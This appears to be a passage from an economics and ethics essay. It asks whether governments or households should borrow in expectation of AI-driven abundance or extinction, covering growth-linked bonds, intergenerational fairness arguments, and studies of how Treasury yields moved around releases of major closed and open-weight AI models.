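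The government also calculates the growth figure that determines what it owes, so investors have to trust its statisticians. Argentina issued growth-linked securities when it restructured its debt in 2005. It later changed the base year for its GDP figures, and investors sued over how it calculated growth for 2013. In 2023 the High Court in London ordered it to pay about €1.3 billion. Even honest statisticians revise GDP for years, so a contract has to specify which estimate counts and what happens when the method changes.

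AI would make these disputes harder to settle. In an economy like the one in Trammell's example of food and string quartets, measured growth slows although everyone is better off, so growth-linked bonds would pay little. GDP could also rise much faster than tax revenue if most of the gains went to lightly taxed capital, and the government would owe more without having collected the money to pay it. Linking the bonds to tax revenue would solve that problem, but it would let the government reduce its debts by cutting taxes.

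Workers who could lose their wages to AI might accept a low return on growth-linked bonds, because they need more protection than listed shares give them in Chen's model. GDP also includes what private companies produce in the country, so a bond linked to it would give workers a claim on profits they cannot buy directly, provided the government could tax those companies' owners to pay for it. If it had to tax wages instead, workers would be paying for their own insurance.

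## Is borrowing fair to the people who would repay?

In the standard model, growth of 30 per cent a year and an extinction hazard of 29 per cent are equally good reasons to borrow. Suppose a government borrows 100 per person for ten years at a real interest rate of 2 per cent and hands out the money to spend, so that taxpayers will owe 122 each. With η at 1, the expected loss of wellbeing from repaying is the same in both cases, equal to what 6 would buy today. Under rapid growth, each taxpayer bears that loss. Under the extinction hazard, most likely no taxpayers will be alive to repay, but if they are, they will be hardly richer than people are now and will each lose as much wellbeing as 110 would buy today.

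The moral reasons for borrowing also differ. If AI brings abundance, borrowers could defend the loan to the people repaying it, because those people will be richer and will barely miss the money. People who borrow because they expect extinction are assuming that no one will be left to repay, which doesn't justify the debt to anyone who survives and has to repay it.

### If nobody is left to pay

If humanity goes extinct before the loan is repaid, the lenders never get back the 100 they paid for the bonds. *A World Climate Bank* (Broome and Foley, 2016) describes how a generation can support its elders while it is young and collect from its successors when it is old. If humanity dies out in between, that generation has paid and receives nothing. People who borrow before AI doom therefore gain at the expense of others alive at the same time. Lenders who chose to buy the bonds have little reason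 to complain, but workers whose compulsory pension contributions paid for the bonds did not choose to lend.

A chance of extinction lowers the expected repayment because the debt may never fall due. If that chance is 20 per cent, the expected repayment on a debt of 150 is 120. This figure does not depend on how much future people matter. Someone who thinks it makes no difference whether they ever exist and someone who thinks their absence would be the greatest possible loss should both use 120, though they will disagree about how much to spend on preventing extinction. A policy that raised the chance of extinction to 30 per cent would cut the expected repayment to 105, but this should not be counted as a saving, since the repayment would fall only because future taxpayers were more likely to be dead or never born.

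Pure time preference is harder to defend when somebody else repays. People may care less about their own later wellbeing, but a government that discounts other people's wellbeing in this way gives them less weight because they were born later. Rendall (2011), in *Climate Change and the Threat of Disaster*, argues that economists who discount the future usually have another reason, such as that the rich need money less, and should state that reason. Removing the 1 per cent for time preference lowers every break-even rate by one percentage point.

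### Taking from richer people

The simplest argument for making a richer generation pay is utilitarian. Moving money from people who benefit little from it to people who benefit more raises total wellbeing. Prioritarians also give extra weight to gains in wellbeing for people who are badly off. Sufficientarians care mainly that everyone has enough for a good life, and think gains above that level matter less or not at all.

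Rendall rejects the utilitarian version because a small benefit to enough rich people can outweigh a severe loss to a few poor people. The economist William Nordhaus gave an example in criticising the Stern Review, a 2006 report on climate change. He calculated that, by the review's reasoning, people should cut average consumption from $6,600 to $2,900 for one year to prevent a fall from $87,000 to $86,900 that starts in two centuries and lasts for ever. With η at 1, the one-year cut hurts about 700 times as much as a single year of the later loss, but the later loss recurs every year for ever, so it adds up to more. The same arithmetic can count against borrowing if the debt permanently lowers investment and every later generation is slightly poorer.

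Rendall's alternative is to minimise expected deprivation, which depends on how many people might fall below a sufficient standard of living, how likely that is and how far they would fall. On this view, taking money from rich future people is easy to justify, but it also matters who gets it. Borrowing to send comfortable people to Italy would not reduce deprivation, however rich their grandchildren turn out to be, but borrowing to feed hungry people would.

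Concern for the worse off can also be a reason to borrow less. Economists can give the worse off more weight by raising η. In the earlier twenty-year example, a higher η raised the break-even rate when no survivable catastrophe was possible, but lowered it when there was a 10 per cent chance of one, because the people repaying after a catastrophe would be those who most need protecting.

The richer-future argument doesn't depend entirely on abundance. Rendall sees no reason why later people should inherit more than we did, so he takes an equal inheritance as the baseline. If someone who spends 10,000 today borrows 100, and under ordinary growth someone who spends 13,500 in twenty years repays 150, the repayer is still much better off than the borrower. A utilitarian would reject that loan, because the repayment reduces wellbeing as much as losing 111 would today, while the borrower gains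 only 100. By Rendall's baseline, the loan does the repayer no injustice. But in a slump or a survivable catastrophe, the repayers are poorer than the borrowers were, and neither standard supports taking money from them.

### Taxpayers who never agreed

Thomas Jefferson argued in a 1789 letter to James Madison that no generation can oblige the next to repay its debts, because the earth belongs to the living. He calculated from mortality tables that half the adults alive at any time would be dead within about nineteen years, and concluded that no nation could validly borrow for longer. He imagined Louis XV's generation borrowing from Genoa, paying no interest for nineteen years, and leaving its successors to pay interest for ever. He argued that the successors would owe nothing if the money had been "eaten, drank, and squandered".

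Borrowing to consume before AI abundance closely resembles Jefferson's example. Since people now live longer, his rule would probably allow a twenty-year loan that taxpayers repaid on time. It would not allow a government to keep replacing old bonds with new ones while it waited for growth. Econlib's *Shall We Borrow from the Children?* makes the same complaint about modern public debt, calling it "not a transaction between consenting adults" when governments roll it over indefinitely.

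Madison, replying to Jefferson in 1790, pointed out that the living also inherit improvements made by the dead, and that some debts, such as those for "repelling a conquest", benefit people not yet born. He thought the debts a generation leaves should not exceed the benefits it leaves with them. A generation that left an abundant AI economy could claim to have passed on far more than it owed. But a worker who had lost a job to that economy and owned no part of it could reasonably reply that the benefits had gone to someone else.

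Rendall (2021), in *Public debt and intergenerational ethics*, argues that future people cannot actually consent to the debt, and that asking whether they would consent is unhelpful because they might refuse out of selfishness. Rendall would instead ask whether borrowers could justify the debt to them on impartial grounds. That seems the better test, but a justification that satisfies the average taxpayer may not satisfy a poor one.

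Suppose a hundred people each spend 10,000 a year and together borrow 10,000, with 15,000 due in twenty years. By then, AI has multiplied total output by ten. Ninety workers have 5,000 a year each, and ten owners have 955,000 each. The table shows their loss of wellbeing from repayment, expressed as the amount of money that would buy the same wellbeing today, with η set to 1.

| How they share the 15,000 | Cost to each worker | Cost to each owner | Average cost |
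|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone pays 150 | 300 | 1.6 | 270 |
| Everyone pays the same share of income | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Owners pay everything | 0 | 16 | 1.6 |

An estimate based only on average income, which has risen tenfold, would put the cost at 15. If everyone pays the same amount, the true average cost is eighteen times that. And if the owners also hold the bonds, most of the money goes from people who are poorer than the original borrowers to people who are nearly a hundred times richer. Today's borrowers cannot choose how a later government will tax.

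### A good bet for whom?

Borrowing to consume has good expected results for the people who get the money. Taxpayers born after the loan get none of it, yet they pay an amount that is trivial under abundance and painful in a slump. Defenders of the loan might say that a risk with good expected results wrongs nobody, even if it turns out badly, but the expected results are not good for these taxpayers.

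*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) examines cases like this, in which one group gets all the benefits of a risky activity and another only bears the risk. Contractualism is the view that an act is wrong if principles nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. In Endörfer's example, ten million people live under flight paths and never fly, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of serious injury from falling debris. One of them, an Amish farmer called Jeb, loses an arm. Full compensation would be $500,000. Paying everyone at risk 50 cents in advance has the same expected value, so contractualists who judge a risk only by people's prospects beforehand have no grounds for preferring one scheme to the other. Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell Jeb that his 50 cents had settled the matter. A taxpayer born after the borrowing who has to repay it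 in a slump has received no such advance payment.

The comparison with Jeb is limited because a slump might never happen, whereas ten injuries are expected among the people under the flight paths, so somebody is almost certain to be hurt. Endörfer accepts that when no injury is foreseeable in this sense, even those who judge a risk by its eventual victims may discount the harm by its probability.

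Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) make a similar distinction in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* In their example, Teresa, a stranger to two children who are going blind, can give them a medicine that would leave both with considerably impaired sight, rated 0.8 on a scale where full sight is 1. Another medicine would leave one child, chosen by chance, with full sight and the other with a severe impairment, rated 0.65. The second medicine gives each child a better expected result, 0.825. But Teresa gives extra weight to the worse off, so she knows she would choose the first medicine if she could see which child would lose, whichever child it was. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that she should choose it now. Their argument doesn't apply when everyone's fortunes rise and fall together, because the choice she would make with full information then depends on the outcome.

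The reply about good bets is therefore weakest in an unequal boom, where some workers are bound to lose even if nobody knows which. It is stronger in a slump that hits everyone alike, but anyone who makes it still has to explain why people who got none of the money should have been part of the bet.

A government can also reduce the harm in advance. Growth-linked bonds lower the repayment in a slump, and a commitment to tax the winners of an AI boom would protect the losers. Both are more like the $500,000 than the 50 cents, because they help the people who turn out to need it. A government that refused to promise either would find it harder to justify its borrowing to those who did badly.

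### Borrowing to protect later people

In the 2011 paper, Rendall sees some case for borrowing from a richer future even for our own consumption, but considers the case overwhelming when the money protects the people who will repay. He compares such borrowing to life insurance. Someone with a good job and growing savings expects to leave a large inheritance, but would leave their family penniless if they died just as the stock market crashed. Rendall thinks they should buy insurance, even if they save less to pay the premiums. Their heirs will probably inherit less than they otherwise would, but still more than the parent has now, and they avoid the risk of being left with nothing.

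Rendall had climate change in mind, and cited an estimate that ambitious action would cost about 1.5 per cent of world income. His insurance would lower the chance of disaster instead of paying out afterwards, since no insurer could cover a worldwide catastrophe. He admits that, in the worst case, people pay for protection and the catastrophe happens anyway. With AI, if the spending failed to prevent extinction, nobody would be left to owe the debt, but the survivors of a lesser catastrophe would be poor and have an extra debt to repay.

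Broome and Foley go further and argue that nobody needs to make a sacrifice to cut emissions. They imagine smog blowing from Windward Island to Leeward Island. The wind is too strong for the Leeward Islanders to send anything back, so they cannot pay their neighbours to pollute less. But if the Windward Islanders regularly float gifts downwind, they can cut their smog and keep some of the gifts as compensation, which can leave both islands better off. Similarly, people today leave their successors both greenhouse gases and useful things such as roads and cities. They could build fewer roads, use those resources to cut emissions, and consume as much as before.

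A World Climate Bank would organise this by selling bonds with terms of up to 300 years, backed by carbon taxes or a share of national tax revenue. The bonds would raise interest rates and displace the least profitable conventional investments. Some of the money would compensate people who lose from the change, including owners of coal and oil that has to stay in the ground.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner calls this kind of arrangement "intergenerational extortion", according to Rendall. Broome and Foley accept that it doesn't remove the injustice, since someone who harms you every day until you pay them to stop has still wronged you, even though the payment leaves you both better off. Maltais (2015), in *Making Our Children Pay for Mitigation*, says people today can set such terms only because they dominate those who come later. He would still prefer borrowing to endless delay, though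 he doubts it would motivate people as much as its supporters hope.

Rendall argues that people built whole economies around fossil fuels before anyone discovered the danger, so climate change is not entirely our fault and we need not pay for everything. That defence is much weaker for AI, because companies are building it now, and some of them warn that it could kill everyone. Fairness seems to require those companies and their investors to pay before later taxpayers do.

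### What later people would have to gain from AI safety

Part of Broome and Foley's argument also applies to AI. Developers take the profits but bear only a fraction of the risk they create, so they have too little reason to be careful. The AI chip tax Jones suggested would work like a carbon tax, and a government could borrow against the revenue to pay for safety.

However, an AI disaster could come much sooner than most of the harm from climate change. Maltais cites an estimate that only 60 to 90 per cent of the warming from a given emission appears within a century, which gives people today little selfish reason to cut emissions. An AI disaster within twenty years would kill or impoverish many of the people deciding whether to prevent it, so they have strong reasons to pay for safety themselves and less excuse for passing on the bill.

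Later taxpayers also benefit differently from borrowing to prevent AI doom than from borrowing to cut emissions. Cutting emissions leaves them a cooler planet to enjoy while they repay the debt. Suppose, instead, that borrowed money cuts the chance of AI doom from 20 to 10 per cent. In eight of every nine futures in which people live to repay, humanity would have survived without the loan. In the ninth, the taxpayers are alive, or were born at all, because of it.

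For a child alive today, borrowing to reduce the risk of extinction is ordinary insurance, worth buying even if the catastrophe never happens. Suppose the government borrows $1,000 per person and the child will owe $1,500. If a life is valued at $10 million, the loan is worthwhile for the child as long as it lowers the chance of extinction by at least 0.015 percentage points.

It is much less clear what people born after the danger has passed would gain. In a 2022 version of their proposal, Broome and Foley repeated that nobody need bear the burden of climate action. Arrhenius, in a response to *A World Climate Bank*, objected that the usual test of whether anybody loses compares the same people in both cases, whereas climate policy changes who will be born and how many. Leaving the future the same total resources is not enough either, because a much larger population could share them and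 be miserable. The difference in numbers is as large as it could be when one of the outcomes is extinction. Rendall suggests imagining later people as souls who negotiate with us, knowing that they will be born into whatever future results. But souls certain to be born would have no reason to pay to prevent extinction.

Someone who thinks it very important that these people exist could still support borrowing for that reason. But valuing humanity's survival is different from claiming that each taxpayer gets good value.

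Spending that also prevents survivable catastrophes is easier to justify to the people who would repay, because whoever is born will face a better future. Take the original loan of 100, with 150 to repay, and suppose abundance never comes. Later people have a 90 per cent chance of spending 13,500 a year and a 10 per cent chance of spending 5,000. With η at 1, repayment would reduce their expected wellbeing by as much as 130 would buy today, while a year in the catastrophe would reduce their wellbeing by as much as about 9,900 would buy. Later people would gain if the borrowed money lowered the chance of a one-year catastrophe by more than about 1.3 percentage points, or of a ten-year catastrophe by more than about 0.13.

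## Do bond markets behave as the argument predicts?

Borrowing in expectation of abundance or doom is worthwhile only if lenders have not already raised their rates to match. Bond prices give some evidence of what lenders believe. The standard model of saving predicts that news that makes either outcome more likely will raise long-term real interest rates.

Economists have compared interest rates with growth forecasts in many countries and found roughly the link that the economic model predicts. But when laboratories have released new AI models, rates have mostly moved opposite to the prediction.

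### Growth forecasts and interest rates

Earlier studies mostly found a weak or negative link between growth and real interest rates, and Chow and colleagues think this was partly due to poor measurement. Most economists calculate the real rate by subtracting expected inflation from an ordinary interest rate, and they estimate expected inflation from past inflation. In September 2023, that method would have put expected US inflation at 3.7 per cent, while professional forecasters expected 2.7 per cent.

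Inflation-linked bonds avoid the problem because their payments rise with prices, so their yields are already real. A bond's yield is the yearly return from buying it at today's price and holding it until it falls due. Chow and colleagues gathered data on inflation-linked bonds from fourteen countries, including the United States, Britain, Brazil and Japan. After adjusting for the risk of default, they compared ten-year real rates with professional forecasts of growth over the same period.

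When forecasters expected one percentage point more growth, the real rate was about 0.6 points higher. Differences in expected growth accounted for 21 to 27 per cent of the variation in rates. The effect shrank to 0.19 points, and explained only 1 per cent of the variation, when measured with ordinary bonds and surveys of expected inflation, which cover many more countries. Chow and colleagues place more trust in comparisons between changes in forecasts and changes in rates, because they cannot measure the level of real rates precisely. These comparisons give estimates from about 0.2 to 1, with an average of 0.53, but changes in expected growth never explain more than a tenth of the changes in rates.

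In the simplest version of the model, this coefficient is the curvature, η. If η is 0.53, a rise in growth from 1 to 30 per cent would add about 15 percentage points to the interest rate, roughly half as much as in the benchmark. The true figure could be higher, because forecasters' answers measure investors' expectations imperfectly, and such errors usually bias an estimate towards zero. But nobody in the sample was forecasting growth anywhere near 30 per cent, so applying the coefficient to AI abundance is a guess.

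The data contain no extinctions either. For the extinction half of the argument, Chow and colleagues rely on studies of individuals, such as one in Malawi where people saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy.

Even the link with growth has more than one possible cause. Interest rates and growth have both drifted down over recent decades, so hundreds of observations may reflect little more than those two long declines. Good investment opportunities can also raise interest rates first and growth later, even if no household spends its future income early. The regressions therefore suggest that interest rates rise when people expect growth, as the argument requires, but they don't show that consumption smoothing is the reason or that anyone could have gained by borrowing.

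### Thirty AI releases

If investors think AI could transform the whole economy, a surprisingly good new model should move even the price of government bonds, which have no direct connection to AI. Andrews and Farboodi looked at 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They compared bond yields over windows of up to 30 trading days before and after each release.

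Yields on US government bonds fell around these releases, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Inflation-linked yields fell too, so the movement was not just a change in expected inflation. The falls began about 10 to 15 trading days before the release date, perhaps because outside experts often get early access to new models.

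Andrews and Farboodi used Metaculus forecasts of when the first general AI system would arrive to judge whether a release was good or bad news for AI progress. The median date moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17, so real interest rates fell when AI seemed to be arriving sooner, which is the opposite of what the borrowing argument predicts.

Bond yields move for many reasons, and 30 dates is a small sample. Andrews and Farboodi therefore drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years and checked how often yields moved as much around those dates. In another test, they kept the real release dates but shifted the bond data backwards and forwards by up to 199 trading days. This allows for laboratories timing their releases in response to one another, though it meant dropping releases after early July 2025. The table shows how often a result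 at least as extreme would occur if AI releases had no effect, after adjusting for the number of bonds tested.

| Releases and test | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|
| All releases, random dates | 4% | 13% |
| All releases, shifted bond data | 8% | 15% |
| Good news for AI progress, random dates | 0.7% | 4% |
| Good news for AI progress, shifted bond data | 3% | 12% |
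| Bad news for AI progress, random dates | 98% | 74% |

Economists usually want a figure below 5 per cent, or at most 10. The results for the good-news releases mostly meet that standard, but those for the full set meet it only over the shorter window. Over that window, yields tended to fall most around the releases that brought the forecast date forward most. This pattern disappeared over the longer window.

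Other news could still explain the falls. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4 four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Andrews and Farboodi found similar results when they left out any single date, although removing certain pairs or trios made the falls statistically insignificant. They also controlled for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news. When they drew their comparison dates from days with Federal Reserve meetings, inflation and jobs reports, Treasury auctions or technology conferences, the falls around good-news releases still stood out at long maturities. It would be surprising if all this were chance, but more than half of the dates are in 2025, when the windows overlap heavily, and a few more years of releases could change the results.

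### Why would better AI lower interest rates?

In the standard model, the fall in yields around an average release could mean that expected annual growth fell by 0.049 percentage points, or that the yearly chance of extinction or limitless abundance fell by 0.098 points. A mixture of the two would also fit. Greater uncertainty about growth would lower rates by leading people to save more as a precaution, but it seems to have played little part.

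These are large changes for a single product launch. Over 30 releases, they add up to a fall of 1.5 percentage points in expected growth or 2.9 points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome. The estimates concern years more than a decade ahead. Unless other news raised that chance between releases, investors would have had to start with an estimate of at least 2.9 per cent a year, which is at least 26 per cent over a decade. That is hard to reconcile with the real rate of 1.6 per cent on thirty-year US debt at the end of 2022.

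Andrews and Farboodi also test the second reading by comparing ordinary Treasury bonds with inflation-linked ones that mature on the same day. Both would be worthless after either extreme outcome, so a change in the chance of such outcomes alone would move both prices by the same percentage. But at maturities of about nine years and longer, ordinary bonds gained more than inflation-linked ones, so fading fears of doom or fading hopes of limitless abundance cannot fully explain the price changes.

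The remaining explanation is lower expected growth, which is an odd response to faster AI progress. It makes more sense if buyers of safe bonds expect to lose out while others gain, as in the newer of Maresca's two models.

Wealthy savers offer another explanation. In Caballero's model, AI shifts income from workers to owners of capital, who value wealth for its own sake as well as for what it buys. Once the economy has settled down, the interest rate is:

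r = ρ ÷ (1 + θW)

Here W is the owners' wealth and θ measures how much they care about being wealthy. If θ were zero, the rate would stay at ρ, the rate of pure time preference, however rich the owners became. With θ above zero, richer owners accept a lower return. The abundance argument assumes that people lose interest in extra money as they get richer, but these owners always keep some interest in it.

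However, in Caballero's model the investment boom raises the interest rate until companies have built most of the AI capital, and the rate falls only afterward. The model therefore implies that good AI news should raise short-term real yields, or at least lower them less than long-term ones. Andrews and Farboodi instead found that inflation-linked yields fell most at short maturities around the good-news releases. Caballero's model is also illustrative and is not fitted to data.

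Kung, Paron and the economist Hanno Lustig argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that yields fall because AI makes government debt safer. They start from the Congressional Budget Office's estimate that if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points a year slower for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue, while spending on programmes such as Social Security would fall by only $43 billion. Faster growth should have the opposite effect, leaving more money to repay bondholders. They calculate that an extra 0.1 points of growth would make the existing debt worth $1.3 trillion more and, if markets took full account of it, lower Treasury yields by about 0.7 points.

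In an earlier sample of 17 releases, ten-year yields fell by 0.09 points over fifteen days. On Kung and Paron's figures, a fall of that size would mean that investors had raised their forecast of growth by about 0.013 points a year. Under the standard model, it would mean that they had lowered their forecast. Kung and Paron also assume that faster growth raises the underlying real rate about one for one in the long run, but in their account the improvement in the government's finances outweighs this effect.

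If this were the main reason, insurance against a US default should have become cheaper around the releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in its price. Yields on highly rated company bonds also fell around good-news releases. If only the government had become safer, the gap between those yields and Treasury yields might have widened, but it did not. AI news could also make companies safer or riskier, however, which complicates that comparison. Kung and Paron themselves point out that Congress might give the money away, as it did when tax cuts in 2001 and 2003 used up the surpluses of the late 1990s.

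None of these accounts explains why yields did not clearly rise after bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the news was not really bad. Metaculus forecasters still became more confident around the 13 disappointing releases that AI would match human intelligence before 2040, by an average of 0.5 points, compared with 1.3 points around the other 17 releases.

The case for borrowing depends on which explanation is right. If investors are right to expect less growth, break-even rates have fallen along with market rates, so there is no new reason to borrow. If government debt has become safer because growth will be faster, a household that shares in the growth has more reason to borrow, and mortgages may have become cheaper too. If bond buyers expect AI to take their wages, others in their position have reason to save. Andrews and Farboodi say they cannot tell from their data which explanation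 is right.

The movements are also too small to determine anyone's plans. A rate 0.1 percentage points lower saves about $100 a year on a $100,000 loan.

### Open and closed models

All the models in Andrews and Farboodi's main sample are closed, meaning people can use them only through the developer or its partners. Anyone can download an open-weight model, modify it and run it on their own computers. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) examined 47 models released between late 2022 and 2025, 24 of them closed and 23 open-weight.

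| Change in thirty-year yields, percentage points | Ordinary Treasuries | Inflation-linked Treasuries |
|---|---|---|
| Closed models | down 0.13 to 0.18 | down 0.07 to 0.10 |
| Open-weight models | up 0.11 to 0.15 | up 0.07 to 0.09 |

When Björkegren combined the two groups, the average effect was close to zero. On this evidence, AI releases as a whole have not made bond investors expect much more or much less of the future than they did in 2022, though news between releases might have.

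The rise around open-weight releases is what the borrowing argument predicts, and either half of the argument could explain it. Open models might spread the gains from AI more widely, so that more people expect to be richer. Or they might be more dangerous, as Yudkowsky believes, because nobody can recall them or repair their safeguards. But Björkegren also suggests a more ordinary explanation, that open models let many more companies build their own AI systems and these companies need to borrow.

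The difference between open and closed models held up in most of Björkegren's tests, but the rise in yields around open-weight releases was sometimes hard to distinguish from the general trend. Open models also tend to be less capable, and many come from Chinese laboratories, but neither fact explained the difference. Whether forecasters had treated a release as good news, the most important distinction for Andrews and Farboodi, also mattered little. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek, whose main models were open-weight, they still found that yields fell around good-news releases, though with less statistical confidence. Both patterns are based on few releases and could easily change.

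### What the level of rates tells a borrower

Yields fell around most of these releases, but interest rates are higher than in 2020. Christensen and Rudebusch studied the natural real rate, the level at which short-term rates should settle once temporary disturbances pass. Many estimates of it have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. If investors had come to expect abundance or doom, AI news should account for some of that rise.

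Bond markets do not seem to behave as the argument predicts. Over the first half of the decade, four estimates of the natural rate each fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points in the three-day windows around AI releases. News about government deficits explained perhaps a fifth of the natural rate's overall rise, and Christensen and Rudebusch call the rest a puzzle. Their totals for AI are much smaller than Andrews and Farboodi's results would suggest, probably in part because such short windows miss any movement in the weeks before a release.

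Some central bankers expect AI to raise rates as the argument describes. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in 2026 that households might save less if they expected their wages to grow faster, and that businesses would need more capital. He had already raised his estimate of the natural rate slightly because of higher productivity.

Businesses' demand for capital can raise interest rates even if savers' beliefs don't change. Technology companies had borrowed $250 billion worldwide by early June 2026, according to Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026), and analysts thought this borrowing and inflation had both helped push thirty-year Treasury yields in May to their highest level since 2007. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) is more sceptical about the role of borrowing. AI companies' borrowing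 affects Treasury yields most when investors see the companies' bonds as close substitutes for Treasuries, but investors have begun to demand a larger premium on many of those bonds, which suggests they see them as less close substitutes. Households pay the higher rate whatever its cause, so if data centres have made loans more expensive and a household's own prospects haven't changed, it has less reason to borrow than before.

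Low rates would be just as hard to interpret. A trader who expects doom profits from betting on rising rates only if other people come to share that fear in time. Otherwise, the trader would do better to spend the money now, and one person's spending is too small to move the market. Interest rates may therefore depend more on the saving plans of millions of households than on the opinions of the best-informed investors. This objection is weaker for abundance, because traders who expect money to keep some value afterwards, if only for status or influence, would have a reason to bet early.

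Anyone whose break-even rate is well above the market rate has to consider that lenders might be right. Suppose someone puts the chance of abundance or doom within twenty years at 50 per cent, thinks lenders put it near zero, and can't say who has the better judgement. If they give both views equal weight, they should use 25 per cent. Abundance and doom then add at most 1.4 percentage points to their break-even rate on a twenty-year loan, instead of 3.5.
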